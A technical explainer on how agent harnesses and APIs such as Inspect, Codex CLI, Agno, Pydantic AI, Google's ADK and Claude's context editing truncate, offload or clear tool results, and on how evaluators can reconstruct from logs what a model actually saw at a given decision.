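# When agent logs differ from what the model saw: recording changes to tool results and context

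## Results cut at a size limit: the Inspect evaluation log

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it calls tools, receives their results and decides on the next step. The code around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input for one call. Before a tool result reaches the model, the harness or the model's provider may cut, clear or summarise it. Any such change is a transformation. The agent's log can still hold the complete result, so a reader may blame the model for ignoring evidence it never had.

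The simplest transformation is a size limit. If a tool result is too long, the harness passes only part of it to the model. Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, applies such a limit by default. A reader who looks in the right part of Inspect's log can usually work out what the model saw.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's introductory guide, *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and the framework can also run coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. UK AISI has helped the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxes, the isolated machines in which an agent's commands run. A misread log can therefore lead to a wrong judgement about what a frontier model can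 do.

### What the log records

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so one shell command can leave three entries in the log. A SandboxEvent covers the execution of the command. A ToolEvent covers the tool call that issued it. The next ModelEvent covers the model call whose input carries the result. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* defines the fields that matter here:

| Field | Documented content | Use to a reader |
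|---|---|---|
| `ToolEvent.result` | "Function return value" | The tool's result, possibly after a cut |
| `ToolEvent.truncated` | "Bytes truncated (from,to) if truncation occurred" | Whether Inspect cut the result |
| `ToolEvent.message_id` | Id of the tool message that belongs to the event | Link from the tool call to the conversation |
| `ToolEvent.error` | Error during the tool call | Whether the model got an error in place of a result |
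| `ModelEvent.input` | Model input, as a list of messages | What Inspect gave the model for one decision |
| `ModelEvent.call` | Raw call to the model's API | The request itself |
| `SandboxEvent.output` | Command output, at most 100 lines | A partial copy of what the command printed |

Only the ModelEvent is evidence about a decision, because it holds the messages for that one call. A reader can use `message_id` to match it with the ToolEvent, which is evidence about the tool.

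`ModelEvent.call` is better evidence than `ModelEvent.input` because it holds the request as it was sent to the provider, but it is often missing. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. To save them all, an evaluator must start the run with the option `--log-model-api`. For a decision forty steps into a run, the list in `ModelEvent.input` is therefore usually the best record available.

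An agent's history grows with each step, so a log that keeps a complete copy of that list for every call grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Since release 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages once and compressed the file more tightly. UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent benchmarks shrank by a factor of about ten. The reduction is larger for longer runs. File size is therefore a weaker reason not to record every input than it first appears.

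### The 16 KiB limit, and three things the reference leaves open

`max_tool_output` sets the limit. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* gives the default as 16 × 1024 bytes, or 16,384. An evaluator can change it for a run, and an individual tool can have its own maximum. Because the limit is in bytes, it allows fewer characters in some languages than in others. In the common UTF-8 encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so the default allows 16,384 English letters or about 5,460 Chinese characters.

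Very large outputs hit a different limit first. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* explains that Inspect raises an error if a command prints more than 10 MiB on one of its output streams or a tool tries to read a file larger than 100 MiB. By default, Inspect reports this error to the model. For outputs between 16 KiB and 10 MiB, the model receives part of the result and depends on a notice from Inspect to tell that the rest is missing.

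UK AISI's reference does not make clear what that notice contains, which part of an oversized result Inspect removes, or whether `ToolEvent.result` holds the text before or after the cut.

The most important question for a reader is whether the field holds the complete text or the shortened text. "Function return value" suggests the complete text, since a function returns its value before any harness can shorten it. But the same event also records the cut, so Inspect must complete the event after cutting and could store the shortened text there. If the field holds the complete text, someone who reads only the ToolEvent will wrongly assume the model saw all of it. If it holds the shortened text, the ToolEvent shows what the model saw, but the original may not be anywhere in the log.

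The length of `result` in any log that contains a cut shows whether the field holds the text from before or after the cut. It holds the earlier text if it is far longer than the limit, and the later text if it is about 16 KiB, perhaps with a few words of notice around it.

The "from, to" pair in `truncated` could give the result's size before and after the cut, or the start and end positions of the bytes that Inspect removed. For a 60,000-byte result, the sizes would be (60000, 16384). The positions would be (16384, 60000) if Inspect dropped the end, or something like (8192, 51808) if it dropped the middle. A range's start cannot be larger than its end, so if the first number is larger, the pair records sizes. The field then shows how much is missing, but not which part.

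An evaluator can test how the installed release cuts long results, instead of inferring it from old logs, by having a tool return a few thousand numbered lines, well over the size limit. The tool message in the next `ModelEvent.input` will contain any notice the model gets, and the evaluator can tell from the line numbers which part of the result was kept.

### Why the final message list misleads

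Each sample in an Inspect log (one test item, run once) has a list of messages as well as its events. The list reads like a transcript of the whole conversation, but it is the wrong record for checking what the model had at step 12, because each sample has only one list and the model may have received a different one at every step.

Compaction, which shortens a long history to fit the context, is the plainest reason a log can differ from what the model saw. UK AISI's *Compaction* states that compaction "affects only the input that the model sees", while the agent retains the core history with all its messages. With default settings, the variant that edits the history starts when the input reaches 90% of the model's context window. It first removes reasoning from older turns, then clears the results of older tool calls but leaves the calls themselves visible. It keeps the three most recent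 calls complete. An agent that read a file ten calls earlier can therefore see that it opened the file but not what the file contained, while the final message list still shows the file in full.

A tool's author can cause the same divergence by setting `model_input`, a function that determines how Inspect plays the tool's results back to the model. This option is easy to overlook because it belongs to the tool's definition and not to the agent. In UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, for example, the built-in tool that lets a model operate a desktop computer plays back at most one screenshot by default, so the conversation can hold twenty screenshots while each model call carries one. The description of `ModelEvent.input` doesn't specify whether Inspect records the list before or after the function runs, so the raw call is safer evidence for tools with this option.

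The model's side of the conversation can differ too. Inspect can run an outside agent through a "bridge", which routes the agent's model calls through Inspect. Since October 2026, an evaluator can attach a filter to the bridge that replaces the model's reply before the agent gets it. According to UK AISI, the ModelEvent then keeps the model's original output, while the agent and all later turns work with the replacement. If a filter on the request supplies the reply and makes no model call itself, that turn has no ModelEvent. Someone who read only the conversation would attribute words to the model that it didn't produce.

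Analysis software can carry this problem over from the logs. Docent is a tool for examining agent runs, made by the research lab Transluce. Its published import rules for Inspect logs convert each sample's messages, scores and metadata, but list no entry for the inputs of individual model calls. Inspect Scout, a transcript scanner, is better in this respect because it exposes the main message thread and the events separately, as Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* documents. A scan for "the agent ignored the evidence" that reads only the message thread will still wrongly flag the agent wherever a transformation removed the evidence from the model's input.

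Even `ModelEvent.input` was not always accurate. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in release 0.3.284 (25 October 2026) that stops logged inputs from changing when an agent later edits a message in place. Before the fix, an agent that replaced an old tool result with a placeholder at step 30 could also change the recorded input of step 10. The model would then appear to have lacked evidence at step 10 that it had. This error could lead a reader to excuse the model wrongly, whereas the others lead readers to blame it wrongly. A reader can't detect it from the input list alone.

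Two other changelog entries affect older logs of bridged agents, so a reader needs to know which release produced a log. Before release 0.3.277, of 6 October 2026, Inspect did not apply `max_tool_output` to tools that it offered to a sandboxed agent through the bridge, so results from those tools could arrive whole even when the limit would have removed most of their text. Inspect began to record calls to these tools as tool events only in release 0.3.283, of 21 October.

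### The opposite fault: a log that holds less than the model had

`SandboxEvent.output` keeps at most 100 lines of what a command printed. Inspect applies this limit to the log entry, separately from the default 16 KiB limit on the tool result. If a command prints 400 lines of 30 bytes each, the total is 12,000 bytes, so the model gets all 400 lines, but the SandboxEvent has only 100. Someone who searches the event for line 250 won't find it and may wrongly conclude that the model never received it.

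Because the two limits use different units, the SandboxEvent can also hold more than the model received. If a web service returns 60,000 characters on a single line, the output is far below the 100-line limit, so the SandboxEvent can contain all of it while the model received about a quarter. Whether the SandboxEvent is too short or complete depends on where the line breaks fall.

Other harnesses also shorten their audit records. LangChain's *HOOK TOOL OUTPUT LIMIT* caps the number of characters of tool output in the notices that the harness sends to audit and notification programs. The notices still include the tool's arguments in full, but an audit trail built on them can lack output text that the model received.

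### Finding what the model had at one decision

Suppose a tool returns 60,000 characters, the agent later gives a wrong answer, and someone accuses the model of ignoring a decisive line in the result. The procedure below shows how to check this, assuming that the result was plain English text at one byte per character and that the evaluator kept the default limit.

1. **Establish the release and the limit.** The log's header gives the creation time, which helps to identify the release. `ModelEvent.config` holds the settings for each model call. An operator may have changed settings while the run was in progress, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* provides a function, `effective_generate_config`, that applies such changes to the original configuration. Here the limit is 16,384 bytes.

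2. **Load the sample with its attachments.** Inspect stores large or repeated blocks of content once and leaves references to them in the events. A reader who skips this step may take such a reference for a cleared result. In Python, the following lines load a sample and list every tool call that Inspect cut:

```python
from inspect_ai.log import read_eval_log_sample

sample = read_eval_log_sample("run.eval", id=42, resolve_attachments="full")
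cuts = [e for e in sample.events if e.event == "tool" and e.truncated]
```

3. **Find the decision.** This means the ModelEvent whose output contains the questionable answer or action. If the agent read the long result at step 8 and gave its answer at step 20, the event to open is the one at step 20.

4. **Find the tool call.** In its ToolEvent, note `truncated`, `error`, `message_id` and the length of `result`. A filled `truncated` field establishes that the model did not get the complete text from this call. With 60,000 bytes returned and 16,384 kept, 43,616 bytes, or 73%, never reached it.

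5. **Look up the message in the decision's input.** Search `ModelEvent.input` at step 20 for the message with that id and read it. If it holds about 16 KiB of text, the question is whether the decisive line lies in the part that survived. If it holds a placeholder, or the message is absent, compaction or some other step removed the result between steps 8 and 20. The input at step 9 then shows whether the model ever had the line. A summary may also stand in for the message, under a different id, so a search for the decisive words themselves is worth the extra minute.

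6. **Check against the request.** If `ModelEvent.call` contains the raw request, compare the text there. If it doesn't, newer logs offer a rough check in `input_context_tokens`, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that the input occupied. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, the complete result would add about 15,000 tokens to the next call and the shortened one about 4,100. For several providers, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, Inspect also logs the provider's id for each request except in batch mode, so an evaluator can at least ask the provider about a specific call.

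7. **Look for the original.** It may be in `ToolEvent.result`, if that field turns out to hold the text before the cut, or in `SandboxEvent.output`, if the command printed no more than 100 lines. For 60,000 characters this means lines of 600 characters on average, which is unusual for ordinary command output. Failing both, the evaluator has to run the command again and hope that the environment has not changed.

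The outcome in this example is fairly good, because a reader can tell that the result was cut and can see from the input at step 20 which text the model had when it decided. But the 43,616 bytes that were cut may be lost, and without them nobody can check whether the tool's output contained the line that the model supposedly ignored.

The raw request records only what Inspect sent, and a provider can still change the context on its own servers before the model processes it.

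### Codex CLI: a marker in the text

Kellogg (*Bluesky Thread*, November 2025) relayed a report by the developer Mario Zechner that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, cut any tool output above 256 lines or 10 KB and gave the model only the first 128 lines and the last 128. Test code in OpenAI's *Move shell to use truncate_text* is consistent with this report, since it computes the opening part as half of the line limit. Under the 10 KB limit, at most 17% of the 60,000-character result would have reached the model.

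That rule appears to be out of date, though people still cite it. In May 2026, *Silent Tool Truncation* (Pan, 2026) still gave 10 KiB or 256 lines as a fixed limit in Codex. But *Agents Don't Paginate* (Vaughan, 2026) treats the line-based cut as historical and describes a user campaign to replace it with a configurable limit in tokens. Codex now has such a setting. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* includes `tool_output_token_limit = 12000`, but only as an inactive example line. If the user sets nothing, Codex uses a default that depends on the model, so there is no single current limit. The limit can now also vary within a session. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that release 0.152.0 lets users set separate limits for individual tools that they connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models. Before that release, one limit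 covered every tool call.

Codex's notice to the model is better documented than Inspect's. In August 2025 OpenAI added a truncation message to tool results to avoid confusing the model with incomplete output, according to the entry in OpenAI's *codex-rs* (2025). A later change covers "code mode", in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools. The default budget is 10,000 tokens for the program's final combined output, not for each tool call, and the model can change it (OpenAI, *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results*). When Codex cuts the output, it puts the original token count at the start and adds a marker with the number of tokens removed. At four characters per token, the 60,000-character result would lose about 5,000 of its 15,000 tokens, and both the model and a later reader could see that it had been cut.

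It is unclear whether Codex also records the cut in a structured field, as Inspect does with `truncated`. The documented trace of a cut is a notice in the text of the result. This is arguably better for a person reading one run, because the notice appears exactly where text is missing. It is worse for counting cuts over thousands of runs, because a program has to search for the notice's wording, which can also appear in legitimate output, for instance when an agent reads an old Codex log.

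Codex also treats the original output differently. One version of OpenAI's configuration page describes the setting as "tokens stored per tool output", which, taken literally, means the cap also applies to the stored history. If so, the history stays close to what the model received, but an investigator who needs the removed middle of an output has to look elsewhere.

When Codex runs inside Inspect, it shortens the output of its own shell commands before it builds the model request, which then passes through Inspect's bridge. Inspect probably won't fill the `truncated` field, because it didn't make the cut. The marker inside `ModelEvent.input` may be the only sign that the model saw only part of the output.

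## Results saved to storage and replaced by an excerpt: Agno, Pydantic AI and Google's ADK

Offloading keeps a copy of text that a size limit alone could permanently lose. When a tool result arrives that is over a size threshold, the harness saves the full text outside the context and puts a short excerpt in the conversation, along with a handle (an identifier or file path for the saved copy). The model can pass the handle to a reading tool to get further slices, each of which arrives as a new tool result.

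Offloading helps an investigator because the original result usually survives. It also makes blame harder to assign, because the model may have been able to fetch a line it never received.

### Agno: one result, records of very different lengths

Agno is an open-source framework for building agents. With the setting `offload_tool_results=True`, it stores any tool result longer than 16,000 characters and gives the model an "envelope" containing the start of the text and a result id. The agent also gets two tools for accessing the stored text, `read_result` and `search_result`, according to Agno's *Offload Tool Results*.

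Agno's *Where Results Live* follows one result everywhere it ends up. The example tool returns an access log of 1,500 web requests, and a user asks which failed. Only request 777 did. The documentation doesn't include the record lengths that the script prints, but the code fixes the log's length at 87,223 characters. According to Agno's *Custom Store Settings*, the envelope previews 20 lines or 1,200 characters by default, whichever is less. Here the preview is the first 20 lines (1,121 characters, or 1.3% of the log), all of which show successful requests.

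One tool call therefore leaves these records:

- The tool hook, a function that the developer wraps around the tool, receives all 87,223 characters.
- The tool message in the stored session holds only the envelope.
- The run output that Agno returns to the application holds the same envelope.
- The file store holds the full text, and an index row gives its location, size, line count, session and run.

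A monitoring tool attached to the hook would log all 1,500 lines. Someone reading only that log would see the failed request and might conclude that the model had overlooked it. The stored session is much better evidence of what the model received. In Inspect, by contrast, the stored conversation could show a complete result that compaction had removed from the model's input.

The model can still get the rest of the log. Agno's *The Result Store* states that one page of `read_result` is 16,000 characters, so reading the whole log would take about six calls, and request 777 would appear on the third page. A search for "status=500" would find that request in one call. But the prompts in this example, Agno's basic example and its settings example all tell the model to use `search_result`. The examples therefore show that the tool works, but not whether a model would use it unprompted.

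If a quota or a write error stops Agno from saving the result, the model gets an envelope marked `stored="false"` with some text from the beginning and the end, and the reading tools can't recover the rest. A hook that logged the full result would then have the only complete copy, even though its log is misleading about what the model saw. The same is true after someone deletes the session, which also removes the stored text, or after the text passes an optional expiry date.

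### Pydantic AI: three treatments, one of which keeps a copy

Pydantic AI, another agent framework, lets the developer choose what happens to a long result. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* documents three treatments:

| Treatment | What the model gets | Full copy kept? | What the marker tells the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | Preview, handle and a sketch of the data's structure | Yes | Where the full result is and which tool reads it |
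| Truncate | The start, the end or both | No | To rerun the original tool for the full output |
| Summarise | A summary written by a model | No | The original length, and to rerun the original tool |

By default, Pydantic AI spills results of 10,000 characters or more, and truncates them if the write to storage fails. Developers can also choose how to handle results of different sizes. One of Pydantic's examples spills results of 100,000 characters or more, summarises those from 20,000 up to that limit, and truncates those from 5,000 up to 20,000. With these settings, Pydantic AI would replace the 60,000-character result from the Inspect example with a summary and store no original to check it against.

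The advice to rerun the tool works for a file that hasn't changed. It is much less useful for a live web service, where a second call may return different data, and it could be harmful if the command changes something each time it runs.

Pydantic AI reduces each result once and keeps the reduced form, so for this transformation the stored history matches what the model received. It also records a spill's handle and size in the result's metadata, so a program can find spills without searching for the marker's wording. The documented metadata keys cover only spills, so a reader has to rely on the marker to detect truncation. If the character limit is too small for both text and marker, Pydantic AI omits the marker, and neither the model nor a later reader can tell from the text that anything is missing.

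Even the "full" copy can be incomplete, because Pydantic AI's shell tool applies its own output limit before the result is saved. If a command prints 300,000 characters and the shell's limit is 100,000, at least two thirds of the output is lost before the offloading code runs.

To summarise a long tool result, the harness sends it to a model in a separate call and files that call under the same conversation. A trace (a structured log of a run) that records model inputs would therefore contain the original text, which helps with recovering it. But someone who searches all the model calls for a decisive line could find it there and wrongly conclude that the agent had seen it when it decided, even though only the summarising call contained it.

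### Google's ADK: the user gets more than the model

In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), developers can write the trimming code themselves. A function registered as `after_tool_callback` runs after a tool finishes and before the result goes to the model. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* uses it in an agent that queries road-traffic data, where one query can return thousands of rows. The callback saves every row in session state, memory the application keeps between turns. It gives the model the first few rows, the total row count and a message that the full result is in background state. The model writes its summary from this sample, while the application can show the user the whole table from session state.

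A user can therefore get a full table with a summary based on its first few rows. If row 900 contradicts the summary, the model appears to have misread the table, although it never received that row.

In Google's example, the model is meant to work only from the sample and has no handle or tool for reading the remaining rows. Google also advises developers to explain in the prompt that tools return samples by design, because the model might otherwise waste calls trying to fetch the rest.

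The code adds the "showing" message to every result that contains rows, even when there are fewer rows than the sample limit, so the message doesn't prove that the callback removed anything. Comparing the total with the number of rows present is a safer check. The code also saves each result under the same name, so a second query overwrites the rows from the first.

Here too, logs can hold more than the model saw. ADK's *Plugins* states that plugins apply to the whole application and run before an individual agent's callbacks, so a logging plugin should get all the rows before the agent's callback trims them. But the callback edits the result in place. If ADK passes the same object to the plugin and the callback, and the plugin writes it to disk only after the callback has run, the log will show the trimmed version. Inspect had a similar fault in its recorded inputs.

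### Did the agent have evidence that it could have fetched?

Suppose the agent in Agno's example answers that no request failed, and the log shows no call to either reading tool. The model's input contained only 20 successful requests and a reference to the rest, so the agent did not ignore the failed request. Its fault was making a claim about all 1,500 requests without checking the others.

An agent can still be responsible for a wrong answer when it has read only an excerpt. If a person reads only the first page of a 1,500-line log, but knew there was more, could read it, and had some reason to do so, they can't excuse a wrong answer by saying that they never had the log. All three conditions hold for the agent in Agno's example. In Google's example, the model knows that more rows exist but can't read them, so the developer who chose the sample is responsible.

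A model can have a handle that doesn't work. If a Pydantic AI agent has a general file-reading tool, that tool replaces the special ones for reading spills, even when its access rules block the folder where the spills are stored. The marker then points the model to a tool that can't open the spill. Handles can also expire. Strands Agents, another framework, can keep offloaded results in memory. By default, it permanently deletes a result after 20 inactive cycles, according to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_plugins.context_offloader.storage*. An agent that tries to read the result after that gets an error. A log should therefore show whether the model had a handle and whether a read would have worked at that step.

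The right fix depends on whether the failed request was in the model's context. If it was, and the model still reported that there was none, the problem is in the model's reasoning or honesty. If the model never fetched the line showing it, a better excerpt or one more sentence in the prompt might be enough.

A faithful log needs the excerpt and every later read, including the text each read returned, because a search may return only some of the matching lines. In Agno's demonstration, 500 lines of a 2,000-line report match the search pattern, but the search returns at most 20 of them. The log also needs to show the order of events, since a read after a decision can't have informed it. In a team of agents, the read may be in another agent's record, because Agno's *Offload Member Results* lets one member read back a result that another produced.

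*Stratum*, a memory system for coding agents, makes this kind of record easier to keep. Each of its tool responses gives the page number, the total number of pages and whether more content exists, a rule that *Stratum* (2026) calls "page safety". Anyone reading a log of those responses can see which part of a result the model had, without having to reconstruct it.

### Do agents fetch the rest?

The best available evidence suggests that agents may not ask for the rest of a shortened result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026), the study behind Vaughan's commentary of the same title, examined session logs from software that connects coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, to seven outside services. The software shortens responses that exceed a token budget. For two of its tools, 37% and 28% of calls returned more than 8,000 tokens. No agent asked for the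 second chunk of a shortened response.

That zero comes from one deployment, and nobody outside the team has verified it. Two other teams contributed data that reproduced some of the study's findings about file searches, but not this one. The paper also gives no total for the responses that exceeded the budget. It counts only explicit requests for the next chunk, which excludes agents that ran a narrower search instead.

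If agents read only the first chunk, its contents matter. Petrova and colleagues simulated an agent's file search on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects for which the files that need changing are known. They compared six ways of ordering the files the search found. The search command's own order put the right file first in 24.2% of tasks. Ordering by keyword overlap with the problem description raised this to 35.0%, or 35.8% with a fallback for tasks where no keyword matched.

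They then took 100 tasks in which the search had found the right file and gave five models the problem description and a shortened list of files. Each model had to name the file most likely to contain the relevant code. Over 4,800 calls, with budgets between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Search command's order | Keyword order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 93.8% |
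| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| gemma4:26b | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 81.8% | 82.5% |

On these tasks, keyword ordering put the right file first in 70–72% of cases instead of 50%. Accuracy barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that "first-chunk inclusion" is what matters. A model can find the right item anywhere in the chunk it reads, so its position there makes little difference.

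The test's numbers are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The prompt told the models that the right file was in the list and that they should ignore the order, so the result may be flat partly because they followed instructions. The paper also doesn't report accuracy separately for lists that lacked the right file, which would have tested inclusion directly. Each model answered in a single turn and could not ask for more.

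In 221 of the 500 tasks, the simulated search never found the right file, so no excerpt could have included it. An investigator who finds a line missing from an excerpt should therefore check whether the stored original contains it before concluding that offloading removed it.

The study doesn't establish how agents behave with Agno or Pydantic AI, which let them search the saved result as well as page through it. Searching for "status=500" takes less effort than reading six pages, so agents may well do it more often. Until this is measured, it is safest to assume the model had only the excerpt unless the log shows that it read more before the decision.

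## Old results cleared on the provider's server: context editing in the Claude API

The harnesses described so far shorten a tool result before sending it to the model, so a copy of the outgoing request shows the shortened version. Anthropic's Claude API, which applications use to send requests to Claude models, can remove tool results after a request arrives. In that case, a copy of the request contains results that the model did not receive.

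Anthropic launched context editing, which clears old tool results on its server, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Long runs fill the context with old file contents and search results, which add to the cost of every call and can distract the model. According to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, context editing improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29% on its own and by 39% when the model could also save notes outside its context. In a 100-turn web-search test, it reduced token use by 84%. Developers would turn the feature on for gains like these, though the figures are Anthropic's own.

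### What the API removes

To clear old tool results, a developer adds an edit named `clear_tool_uses_20250919` to the request. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents five settings for it:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `trigger` | 100,000 input tokens | Clearing starts when the prompt exceeds this size (or a set number of tool uses) |
| `keep` | 3 tool uses | The most recent calls whose results stay |
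| `clear_at_least` | None | If the API can't remove this many tokens, it removes nothing |
| `exclude_tools` | None | Tools whose calls and results always stay |
| `clear_tool_inputs` | False | If true, the arguments of the cleared calls go as well |

Once the prompt exceeds the trigger, the API replaces tool results with placeholders, oldest first, until only the number set in `keep` remain. Claude then receives the edited prompt. By default, the tool calls stay visible. Inspect's compaction also leaves them visible and follows much the same rule, but it runs before Inspect sends the request.

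The `clear_at_least` setting sets a minimum size for each clearing because of caching. Anthropic charges less for the opening part of a prompt if it has recently processed the same text, and replacing an old result changes that text. One of Anthropic's sample configurations sets the trigger at 30,000 tokens and requires each clearing to remove at least 5,000. If a prompt of 34,000 tokens contains only 4,000 tokens of old results, the API leaves them all in place. A reader who knew only the trigger would assume that the API had cleared them, and would wrongly blame the clearing if the model failed to use them.

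The clearing happens on the server, so the application keeps its complete history and sends it again with the next request. Anthropic tells developers that they don't need to sync their copy with the edited version. As a result, the stored history never shows that anything was cleared.

### Why a saved request is not enough

Suppose an agent makes 11 tool calls and then gives a wrong answer. The harness saves every raw request, as Inspect does with `--log-model-api`. The saved request for the final answer contains all 11 results, but the model received only the last three because the server cleared the rest. Someone who searches the saved request finds the decisive line in result 5 and wrongly concludes that the model ignored it.

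The only warning in the saved request is the `context_management` field, which holds the edit's settings. The field shows that clearing was possible, but not whether it happened. A log that keeps only the list of messages doesn't include this field.

The example in Agno's *Context Editing* asks an agent to make at least three web searches on AI regulation in the US and then summarise the latest developments. Its settings clear old tool results once the prompt has more than two tool uses, and keep only the latest one. If the agent makes three searches one after another, it writes the summary with only the third set of results in its context, plus anything it wrote down between searches. Agno's local database stores the history independently of the server's edits, so if the summary leaves out a law that appeared in the first search, the omission will look like carelessness to someone reading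 the database.

The request can also lack text that the model received, such as the placeholders. Another example involves Anthropic's memory tool, which lets Claude write notes to files. According to Anthropic, Claude gets an automatic warning to save important information when the context approaches the clearing threshold. The API presumably adds this warning itself. If so, a client's log would show the agent interrupting its task to write notes, but not the warning that prompted it.

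Unlike truncation, clearing lets the model see each result in full for at least the next step in a run with one tool call at a time. The model may have copied the decisive line into a reply or a memory file before the API cleared it. Claude's own messages survive this edit, and so do the arguments of its calls unless the developer sets `clear_tool_inputs` to true. A reader should search these messages and arguments before concluding that the model had lost the line.

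Parallel calls may be an exception. If the agent in Agno's example ran all three searches in one turn, the results would arrive together, and the rule, read literally, would clear two of them before the model had read either. Anthropic doesn't address this case, so a developer who allows parallel calls should test it.

Developers could avoid the problem by clearing results in their own code, but on Anthropic's newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1), editing earlier turns this way can invalidate the reasoning blocks in every later turn. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API rejects a request with invalidated blocks unless the developer agrees to drop them. Server-side clearing never invalidates these blocks, so developers have a technical reason to prefer it even though it leaves a less accurate log.

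### What the API reports

The API's response includes a list called `applied_edits`. In Anthropic's example, the entry for tool results gives two numbers:

```json
{
  "type": "clear_tool_uses_20250919",
  "cleared_tool_uses": 8,
  "cleared_input_tokens": 50000
}
```

This shows that clearing happened and how much text it removed, but not which eight results were cleared. A separate entry covers old reasoning, which the API can also clear and which a Claude Code fault dropped in March and April 2026.

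When an application streams a response, receiving it piece by piece, the list of edits arrives only in the final `message_delta` event, so a logger that saves just the text will miss it. If the connection breaks early, the list may never arrive.

Agno stores the list in the `provider_data` field of the message that came with it, so a reader can match the numbers to a particular model call. Its sample script is less useful for an investigation because it searches backwards through the messages and prints only the latest edit. To investigate an earlier decision, the reader needs the edit attached to that decision's message.

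Anthropic's token-counting endpoint, which measures a prompt without running the model, accepts the same edit settings and returns the prompt's size before and after clearing. In Anthropic's example, `original_input_tokens` is 70,000 and `input_tokens` is 25,000, so the edit would remove 45,000 tokens, or 64% of the prompt. The endpoint only previews what the API would do and doesn't record what it did in an earlier call, but an investigator who has the saved request and its settings can run the count afterwards.

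### Reconstructing a decision after 11 tool calls

With 11 tool uses in the request, a `keep` of 3 and no excluded tools, the API should clear 11 − 3 = 8 results, which can be checked against the count in `applied_edits`. The API clears the oldest results first, so when the model answered, it had placeholders for results 1 to 8, including result 5, and the full text of results 9 to 11.

This calculation assumes that the count covers everything missing from the request, including results the API had already cleared for earlier requests. Anthropic's description of the list as the edits applied "to your request" supports that reading, as does the agreement between the numbers here. A reader can check this in the next response, where the count would stay at eight or rise to nine if it includes earlier clearings, but fall to zero or one if it covers only new ones.

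Now suppose the developer excluded one tool and the log didn't save the settings. Call 2 was a web search, call 5 was a database query, and the other nine calls read files. The API reports seven cleared results, and at least three explanations fit that count. The last column assumes that the oldest eight results total 50,000 tokens, including 12,000 from the web search, 2,000 from the database query and 6,000 from call 8.

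| Possible settings | Results cleared | Older result that stayed | Tokens cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 3, exclude the web search | 1 and 3–8 | 2 | 38,000 |
| Keep 3, exclude the database query | 1–4 and 6–8 | 5 | 48,000 |
| Keep 4, exclude nothing | 1–7 | 8 | 44,000 |

The count of seven is consistent with all three explanations. If the decisive line was in the database result, the model had it in context only under the second.

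The number of cleared tokens can distinguish the three possibilities, because their totals are far apart. In practice the totals would be approximate, since the reader has to estimate each result's size and the placeholders take up some space. If the web search and the database query had returned results of about the same length, the token count would not distinguish them either.

Saving the list of excluded tools removes the doubt. If the reader knows that the developer excluded the web search, the seven cleared results must be the first seven from the other tools. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a call to an excluded tool takes up one of the three `keep` places, but this affects how many results the API clears, which the response reports, and not their order.

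The following should therefore be in the log for every call:

- the full message list as the client sent it, with each tool call's name and id
- every setting of the edit, with the defaults written out, because Anthropic could change them
- `applied_edits` from that call's response, or an explicit note that the API reported no edits
- the number of input tokens in the response
- the model, the date and the service that handled the request

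The last item matters because the same settings can lead to clearing in different places. LiteLLM is a gateway, software that passes an application's requests to different providers. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, it forwards these edits when the request goes to Claude through Anthropic, which then applies them. If the request goes to an OpenAI model, LiteLLM clears the old results itself. In that case, a copy of the request taken as it leaves the gateway would show what the provider received, but the application's own copy would not.

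An investigator who has the settings but not the response may still be able to use the token-counting endpoint to check whether result 5 was cleared. They can add a few hundred words to result 5 in a saved request and count the tokens again. If both the original size and the size after clearing rise, result 5 stays in the prompt. If only the original size rises, the API clears it. The test depends on the endpoint still applying the rule that was in force during the run. On the newest models, changing an old result could also invalidate later reasoning and distort the count.

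A log without `applied_edits` may contain indirect signs of clearing. The number of input tokens and the number of tokens read from the cache should both drop sharply when the API first clears results. *Trajectory bundles* describes a log that could show these drops, kept by the agent harness OpenClaw, which records the usage and cache data that the provider returns. OpenClaw also records the prompt it sends, but with server-side clearing that prompt still contains the results that the API then clears.

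It would be simpler if the API listed the ids of the results it cleared. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a log entry for each change to the context, with the ids and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text) of the content before and after the change. In that design the harness writes the entry. When the provider makes the change, the harness has only the content from before it, so Anthropic would have to supply the ids and hashes of the content after it.

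### Clearing in the client: SWE-agent

When the client clears old results itself, the outgoing request matches what the model sees. LangChain's *Class ClearToolUsesEdit* documents a client-side imitation of Anthropic's edit, with the same 100,000-token trigger and three results kept in its example. The developer chooses the placeholder text ("[cleared]" in the example), so a reader can search a saved request for it and see which results it replaced.

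SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is an older example, built to solve programming problems through commands designed for language models. Its history processors, code that edits the message list before a model call, can replace old tool results with a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." Both the model and a later reader can see from this line how much is missing.

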